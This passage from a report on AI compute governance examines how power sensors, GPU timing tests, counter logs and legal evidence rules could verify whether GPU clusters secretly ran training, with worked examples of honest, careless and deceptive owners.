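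An owner could deliberately cause a silent failure by including a little training in the data that sets the monitor's threshold. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold. Training then made up just over 5 percent of the set, which raised the threshold above the scores of one hidden training run, so the monitor no longer flagged any of that run.

An inspector can test a monitor by running known training and seeing whether the monitor raises an alarm. This test would have exposed the mistake with idle time, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. But the monitor affected by the 90 seconds of deliberate contamination would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training while missing training that ran beside inference. The inspector therefore has to test with disguised training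 too, and make sure the owner can't train anything during the recordings.

An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor also reacted to ordinary scientific-style calculations and to training that discarded every change to the model. An alarm can still help test a counter log. If the log shows uninterrupted inference during the alarm, the inspector can ask what that GPU was doing at that time.

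These detection rates are excellent, but they come from a small experiment with a 168-million-parameter model running on one GPU. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor or include the diluted form of LoRA that was hardest to detect in earlier studies. When the monitor relied on recordings from a single day, it also wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same inference work on other days. A company that serves many models to a changing mix of customers would have to declare and record far more kinds of work.

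### Timing a GPU's answers

An inspector can also look for hidden work without a power sensor, by sending a GPU a task and timing its answer. If another program is using the same parts of the chip, the answer takes longer. Monfared and colleagues tested four such tasks:

| Task | Main resource it uses | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Search for an input whose hash is below a target | General computing units and memory | T4 |
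| Perform a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result | General computing units | T4 |
| Multiply large matrices as part of a search | Tensor cores | H100 |
| Hash random data stored in the GPU's memory | Main memory | H100 |

Each task includes a fresh nonce, and the inspector checks both the answer and the delay. Search times depend partly on luck, so the inspector needs many searches. The times follow an exponential distribution, so the average of 100 searches still has a typical random error of about 10 percent. The chain of calculations gives much steadier times.

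On the T4, the researchers ran the hash search alone, then beside a language model using about 2 gigabytes of memory, then beside one using about 9. The larger model delayed the answers more. They found a similar pattern with the matrix task on the H100.

For the memory task, researchers placed 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and repeatedly asked for a hash. Answers took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead of the GPU's. When the researchers also ran a 72-billion-parameter language model, the GPU did not have enough memory for both, and the delay showed that some of the random data had moved to the host.

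Monfared and colleagues designed the tasks for an inspector who trusts neither the host nor the GPU. They also describe three easier cases, in which the inspector can trust a protected area of the host, Nvidia's confidential computing, or the whole host but not the GPU. They present the delays as indications of activity rather than proof, and did not calculate how often the tests would miss hidden work or raise false alarms.

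A fast, correct answer is better evidence than a slow one, because an owner can delay an answer but can't make a GPU work faster than its hardware allows. A fast answer shows that a suitable GPU had capacity to spare, though it may not be the GPU in question, because the owner could send the task to an idle one of the same model. A slow answer could come from permitted inference, a network delay or hidden training. The experiments used language models as the competing work and did not test whether delays could distinguish training from inference.

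The tasks are therefore best suited to checking a claim that GPUs are idle, and are less practical for GPUs that serve customers. The three computing tasks increased power use, and running them continuously slowed the language models. The memory task hardly affected speed, but on an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory it would leave only 20 gigabytes for the customer's work.

### What an inspector would need

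| Check | Access | Sensor | Reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare logged power with measured power | GPU or server power cables | A calibrated power meter | Each card's normal error and the power used by other parts |
| Limit the total computation | The site's power supply and a list of its chips | A sealed energy meter | The most operations each chip can perform per joule |
| Limit the hidden computation | The declared program and its data, as well as the power supply | An energy meter and a way to observe clock speed | The energy used when the inspector runs the program again |
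| Recognize declared work from current | Each GPU's power cable, and supervision of the reference recordings | A coil and a fast recorder | Several days of every declared activity, with examples of disguised training for testing |
| Time a GPU's answers | A network connection and permission to run tasks | A clock outside the owner's control | Normal answer times for that GPU model, both idle and busy |

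For any of the electrical checks, the inspector also has to protect the sensor and confirm that no other cable supplies power. Kimpson's coil, for example, did not measure the current the H200 drew through its PCIe slot.

Even perfect sensors on every declared GPU would not detect an undeclared server in another room. A meter on the site's grid connection would include that server's electricity, but a 4-kilowatt server uses only 0.004 percent of the power at a 100-megawatt site. An inspector would probably have to search the building to find it.

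## Judging counter readings as regulatory evidence

Current AI rules require much less than sealed meters and building searches. Several apply only above a certain amount of training computation, but developers mostly estimate how much they use themselves. None appears to name counter readings as evidence.

### What regulators ask for now

The most detailed instructions come from the EU. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have extra duties, including testing them and reporting serious incidents. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to estimate training compute. A developer may use any method, as long as in its best judgment the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. The Commission expects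 the developer to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

The annex describes two common methods. One estimates the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. The other uses the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the total in FLOP, *N* the number of GPUs, *L* the time in seconds, *H* each GPU's peak rate and *U* the average utilization. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used A100s for 200,000 GPU-hours. With a peak rate of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50 percent utilization, the total is

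200,000 × 3,600 × 300 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

Counter readings could provide a value for *U*, but the Commission assumed one in this example. The annex mentions "tracking" GPU usage without naming any counter or type of telemetry.

In the formula, *U* must be the fraction of their peak arithmetic rate that the GPUs achieved. A developer could easily use the utilization figure from nvidia-smi instead, which is the fraction of time in which any program was running on the GPU. That figure could be 98 percent on GPUs working at 40 percent of their peak rate, which would make the estimate almost two and a half times the true value.

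A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and still be within the accepted 30 percent margin.

Even a perfect count of operations would not match the legal total, because the Commission decides what to include partly by purpose. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic text and trains on the best ten, the Commission includes the computation for all 100. Generating the samples is inference, so a classifier that detects training would miss it. The Commission excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments and intermediate results that the GPU recalculates to save memory, although the counters record all of these operations. A regulator therefore needs the developer's account of what each job was for to work out the legal total from a counter total.

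The US states require less. California's law SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers must publish details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. In these reports, developers do not have to state or prove how much computation they used. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

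SB 53 could eventually lead to a demand for evidence. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. This might encourage the state to measure computation, or to replace the threshold with something easier to check.

New York has already made such a change, but only for its extra duties. It now decides which developers are "large" by their revenue instead of their computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The state still defines a frontier model by training computation. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Transparency reports must contain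 the same seven basic items as in California, which are listed in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also file disclosure statements with the state and renew them every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large AI companies, under a law the governor signed on July 6, 2026 (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). According to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026), these audits concern the companies' safety practices.

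The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, also calls for outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (accord, as quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, Free Press Journal, 2026). The controls concern hazards such as cyberattacks, biological threats and models that break into other systems, so the auditor is not asked to measure computation.

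Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that they have set no date for finishing the audits. An auditor might still look at counter readings if a company uses them as one of its controls, for example to detect unauthorized GPU jobs. The auditor would then check whether the control works, which is much easier than establishing how much computation took place.

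### Four uses for a reading

How good a reading has to be depends on how a regulator wants to use it. The least demanding use is to *support a self-report*. A developer that measures utilization will probably give a better estimate than one that assumes 50 percent. Protecting the reading against tampering would add little here, because a dishonest developer could put a false total in the report.

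A reading can also *trigger an inspection*. The regulator then needs only a reasonable suspicion, since an inspector will look for better evidence. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly identified 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3.1 percent of other runs. Suppose those rates applied to 1,000 sites, of which ten were secretly training. The regulator would get about ten correct alarms and 30 false ones, so each alarm would have about a one-in-four chance of being correct. That could justify a visit but not a fine. Because the classifier produces a probability, the regulator can lower the threshold for an alarm to miss fewer violations, though this would mean more visits.

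To pass an audit, an owner has to show that something did not happen. Before approving a cluster as inference-only, an auditor needs readings that cover nearly every GPU for nearly the whole period, because even a million genuine readings from 999 GPUs don't show what the thousandth GPU did.

Proving a violation requires fewer readings but more certainty about each. One hour of training on one GPU would break an inference-only rule, so the regulator does not need readings from the rest of the month. But the owner has a strong reason to dispute the reading, and may argue that its own monitoring software was unreliable. In a US civil case, the government usually has to show that the violation more likely than not occurred, while in a criminal case it has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

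### Five tests of a reading

*Origin* means which GPU produced the reading and when. A permanent GPU identifier helps if the inspector can match it to a chip in the rack, but software on the host can attach any identifier to any number. A signature from the chip would be much better evidence.

To interpret a reading, the inspector needs to know the counter's *configuration*: which event it recorded, over what period and with which driver version.

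To check *completeness*, the inspector compares the log with a list of every GPU on the site and every hour of the period, then asks the owner to explain any gaps. Innocent gaps are common, so a log with none may deserve a closer look.

*Integrity* means that nobody changed the value between the counter and the log. Ordinary readings are weakest here because the owner controls the kernel module and everything above it.

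*Chain of custody* is about who has held the log since it was saved. A regulator can strengthen it with little effort by having the owner send a hash of each day's log by midnight. At 32 bytes a day, a month of hashes takes less than a kilobyte and reveals nothing about the owner's business. If the owner edits the log for day 3 after learning on day 20 that an inspector is coming, the log will no longer match the hash the regulator already has.

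Daily hashes force a dishonest owner to decide each day what to falsify, before it knows what an inspector will ask or what other evidence will turn up. They do not reveal a log that was already false when the owner hashed it.

| Test | Supporting a self-report | Triggering an inspection | Passing an audit | Proving a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The owner's statement | The site or GPU to visit | Every GPU matched to the site's chips | Evidence that links the reading to one GPU and time |
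| Configuration | The right metric | The right metric | Settings and software versions | Settings that an expert can explain and test |
| Completeness | Enough data for an average | Very little | Nearly every GPU and hour | The period of the violation |
| Integrity | Good faith | No obvious errors | Signed readings or outside measurements | Enough support to survive the owner's challenge |
| Chain of custody | A saved file | Very little | Hashes or copies held by the regulator | A record of everyone who handled the data |

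### How US courts treat computer-generated records

American courts admit computer records fairly readily. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a record must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is genuine. For the output of a computer or instrument, the party can do this by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the record genuine. The other side can still challenge it, and the jury may give it no weight.

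Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify such a process in writing instead of appearing in court. Rule 902(14) allows similar certificates for copies of electronic data, which examiners usually verify by comparing hashes. A party using either certificate must give its opponent notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

An examiner could easily certify that the regulator's copy of a counter log is identical to the file on the owner's disk. Certifying that the log accurately describes the GPU is harder, because whoever certifies this would have to know how the monitoring software worked and which driver was running. The owner's engineers are the most likely to know. An Nvidia engineer could explain how the standard driver works but could not say whether the owner had replaced it.

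Courts also restrict *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a map on which Google Earth had marked a location from its coordinates. The court held that an automatic marker is not hearsay, because no person made the statement, and that the rules on authentication cover doubts about the machine's accuracy. Courts would probably treat a power reading that software records every second the same way.

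An engineer's note that a cluster ran "inference only" is a human statement. The cluster's owner could use it in its own defense if it qualified as a business record, which requires, among other things, that someone made it at about the time of the events and as a regular practice. The court can exclude a business record if the circumstances suggest that it is untrustworthy. A log that the owner started only after hearing about an investigation would be open to that objection. The regulator could introduce the note more easily, because a party's own statements are generally admissible against it.

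Unlike a reading of 380 watts, which is a measurement, a classifier's output such as "this was probably training" is a conclusion that a court would normally expect from an expert. Under Rule 702, the party offering an expert has to show that, more likely than not, the method is reliable and the expert applied it reliably to the case. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same standard to machine-generated conclusions that a party offers without an expert. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. A regulator could cite the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, but the owner could reply that they tested single servers, not a large commercial cluster.

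Missing logs can also have legal consequences. If a party to a federal civil case loses electronic records that it should have kept for the case, and nobody can replace them, the court can order measures to repair the harm. It can presume that the records were unfavorable only if the party meant to keep them from its opponent. If the court could tell a crash from a deliberate deletion, an owner whose logger crashed would therefore be in a much better position than one that deleted the same five days of logs.

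These rules apply in full only in federal court. Federal agencies can generally admit a wider range of evidence in their own hearings, and a treaty inspectorate would need its own rules. Getting counter readings admitted is therefore probably easier than persuading whoever decides the case that the owner did not alter them.

### Are readings from the owner worth collecting?

One view is that owner-supplied readings are worthless against a determined cheat. A log is useful evidence only if it would probably look different if the owner were cheating:

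odds of cheating after seeing the log = odds before × (chance of this log from a cheat / chance of this log from an honest owner)

If a skilled cheat can always produce a log as clean as an honest owner's, a clean log does not change the odds that an owner is cheating. Collecting ten times as many readings would not help, and it could do harm if a regulator with a large archive felt well informed and made fewer visits. Kimpson and colleagues write that the protected paths and attested monitoring firmware such readings depend on "do not yet exist".

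This argument is sound only when the cheat is skilled and the regulator has nothing to compare with the log. But many false reports would probably come from people who made a mistake or hid something in a hurry.

Supporters of a second view would collect the readings, compare them with other evidence and punish false records severely. Each independent source would give a cheat more to falsify. Sources could include electricity bills, chip purchases, repair records, tenants' own logs and employees, whom California's law protects if they report certain dangers. Some checks need only cheap equipment. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari used a consumer smart plug to check the GPU's reported power during 49 workloads.

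If owners must keep a log, hiding a violation also requires somebody to create false records every day, whereas without a log the owner could simply say nothing. Those records may later show that the violation was deliberate. Under US federal law, a person who falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. An engineer might be willing to run a questionable training job for an employer but not to risk prison by falsifying records.

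This approach is currently weak because the penalties in the state laws are small. California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Both states define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that each frontier developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its efforts.

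The EU can impose much larger fines. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 300 million. One of the grounds for a fine is supplying misleading information in response to a formal request.

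A third view is that regulators should rely only on readings from protected hardware or external sensors. The Volkswagen diesel case supports this view. For several years the company sold cars whose software recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted, so the cars passed official tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by attaching their own instruments and driving on ordinary roads. The prospect of punishment had not stopped Volkswagen, which later pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

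The case for protected measurements is even stronger for agreements between rival governments, because no court can imprison a foreign government's engineers and a government that suspects its rival of cheating may cheat too. O'Gara and colleagues argue that verifiable assurances could reduce the pressure to race. They also suggest that reliable monitoring could make governments less likely to extend export controls to more countries, which would give chip makers a reason to cooperate.

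Inspectors who use external sensors still need the owner's records. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work really ran, because a power meter cannot confirm this by itself. The monitor that Kimpson tested with a current sensor also starts from the owner's declaration of what the GPU will do, which the inspector can then check against the sensor's readings.

Corroborated logs are probably good enough for a rule that requires companies to report very large training runs, if the penalties are high enough to matter. They are not good enough for a treaty that bans training and has to work against a hostile government. A regulator that waits for perfect hardware before collecting anything would lose the chance to catch careless violations in the meantime.

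### Readings against the owner's interest

A reading that hurts the owner is more credible than one that helps the owner. An owner that promised to run only inference has an obvious reason to delete signs of training and almost no reason to invent them. Courts apply similar reasoning under Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3), which allows some statements by unavailable witnesses because a reasonable person would not have said something so damaging to themselves unless they believed it.

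Suppose 1,000 owners promise not to train and 100 of them break the promise. Of those 100, 70 falsify their logs successfully and 30 leave signs of training. Of the 900 honest owners, 9 (1 percent) have logs that wrongly suggest training.

| Log | Honest owners | Cheating owners | Share of owners who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows training | 9 | 30 | 77% |
| Shows no training | 891 | 70 | 7% |

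In an invented example, a regulator puts the chance of cheating at 10 percent before seeing a log. A log that shows training raises that to 77 percent, while a clean log lowers it only to 7 percent. Whatever the exact figures, a clean log is weak evidence when most cheats can produce one.

A reading that counts against the owner can still be wrong. The classifier may have made a mistake, an engineer may have left a test value in the monitoring system, or an intruder may have tampered with the system. The regulator also has to work out which readings would help the owner. Under a ban on training, an owner gains by reporting less of it. If the rule allows declared training, a high reading could help the owner, who might exaggerate the declared job to explain electricity used by a secret one.

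### One cluster under three owners

The opening example, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs that supposedly ran only inference for a month, shows how the tests work together. Suppose the GPUs are A100s, and the agreement allows an inspector to visit, receive daily hashes and read a sealed meter on the building's power supply. The GPUs do not sign their readings. The operator has to account for 720,000 GPU-hours over 30 days.

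| Test | Honest owner | Careless owner | Deceptive owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Every identifier matches a chip in the racks | The log uses GPU numbers that changed after a reboot | Every identifier matches a chip in the racks |
| Configuration | Metrics and driver versions on file | No driver version recorded after an update | Metrics and driver versions on file |
| Completeness | 99.6% of GPU-hours | 99.3% of GPU-hours | 99.6% of GPU-hours |
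| Integrity | No contradictions in the log | Missing samples stored as zeros | No contradictions in the log |
| Chain of custody | All 30 hashes match | The owner sent only 25 hashes | All 30 hashes match |

To limit false alarms from the classifier, the inspector looks only for GPUs that seem to be training for most of an hour. The inspector still finds 12 among the honest owner's GPUs, all of which were running the same unusual inference program. The owner runs the program again while the inspector watches, and the alarms return.

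The inspector uses the log and the building's other equipment to estimate that the sealed meter should show about 290,000 kWh, with an error of up to 3 percent. The reading falls within that range, so the inspector can report that the evidence is consistent with the declaration. That is enough to support a self-report and might satisfy a modest audit. The honest owner still cannot prove that nobody changed the counter readings, and would benefit from GPUs that signed them.

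The careless owner's logger crashed on 40 GPUs for five days, and a script filled the gap with zeros. The GPUs look idle in the log, but each one's energy total rose by 30 kWh during the gap, an average of 250 watts. That matches the cluster's usual inference load, but it doesn't prove what the GPUs were doing. At 40 percent of peak speed, they could have performed about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in the missing 4,800 GPU-hours. That is about 0.002 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens.

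The careless owner's log also shows eight GPUs that seem to be training for six hours one Saturday. The inspector finds the job in the cluster's scheduling records, and the engineer who ran it says they were fine-tuning a small model and didn't know about the ban. This is good evidence of a violation, because the owner had no reason to invent the readings and both the scheduling records and the engineer's account support them. The rest of the audit is unfinished. Poor records are a reason to look more closely at the five missing days, but they don't show that the owner trained anything then.

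The deceptive owner trains on 200 GPUs all month. Its modified kernel module replaces their readings with slightly altered copies of readings from GPUs that are doing inference. The owner creates the false log before sending each day's hash, so every hash matches. At 40 percent of peak speed, the 200 GPUs perform about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP that month. This is far below all current thresholds for advanced models, but the training clearly breaks an inference-only agreement.

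On paper this owner looks exactly like the honest one, so the log would give the inspector no reason to visit and would pass the audit. The sealed meter gives a different result. If a GPU draws 380 watts during training and 250 during inference, the hidden work uses an extra

200 × 0.13 kW × 720 hours = 18,720 kWh,

or about 6.5 percent more than the inspector expected. This exceeds the 3 percent error, but it doesn't prove that training took place, since a faulty cooling system could use as much. It does justify an unannounced visit, during which the inspector can copy the loaded kernel module, attach current sensors and interview the engineers. If the inspector finds the modified module, the month of false readings becomes evidence that the owner meant to deceive.

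If the owner had trained on 50 GPUs instead of 200, the extra electricity would have been 4,680 kWh, or 1.6 percent of the expected total. That is within the meter's normal error, so the cluster would probably have passed.
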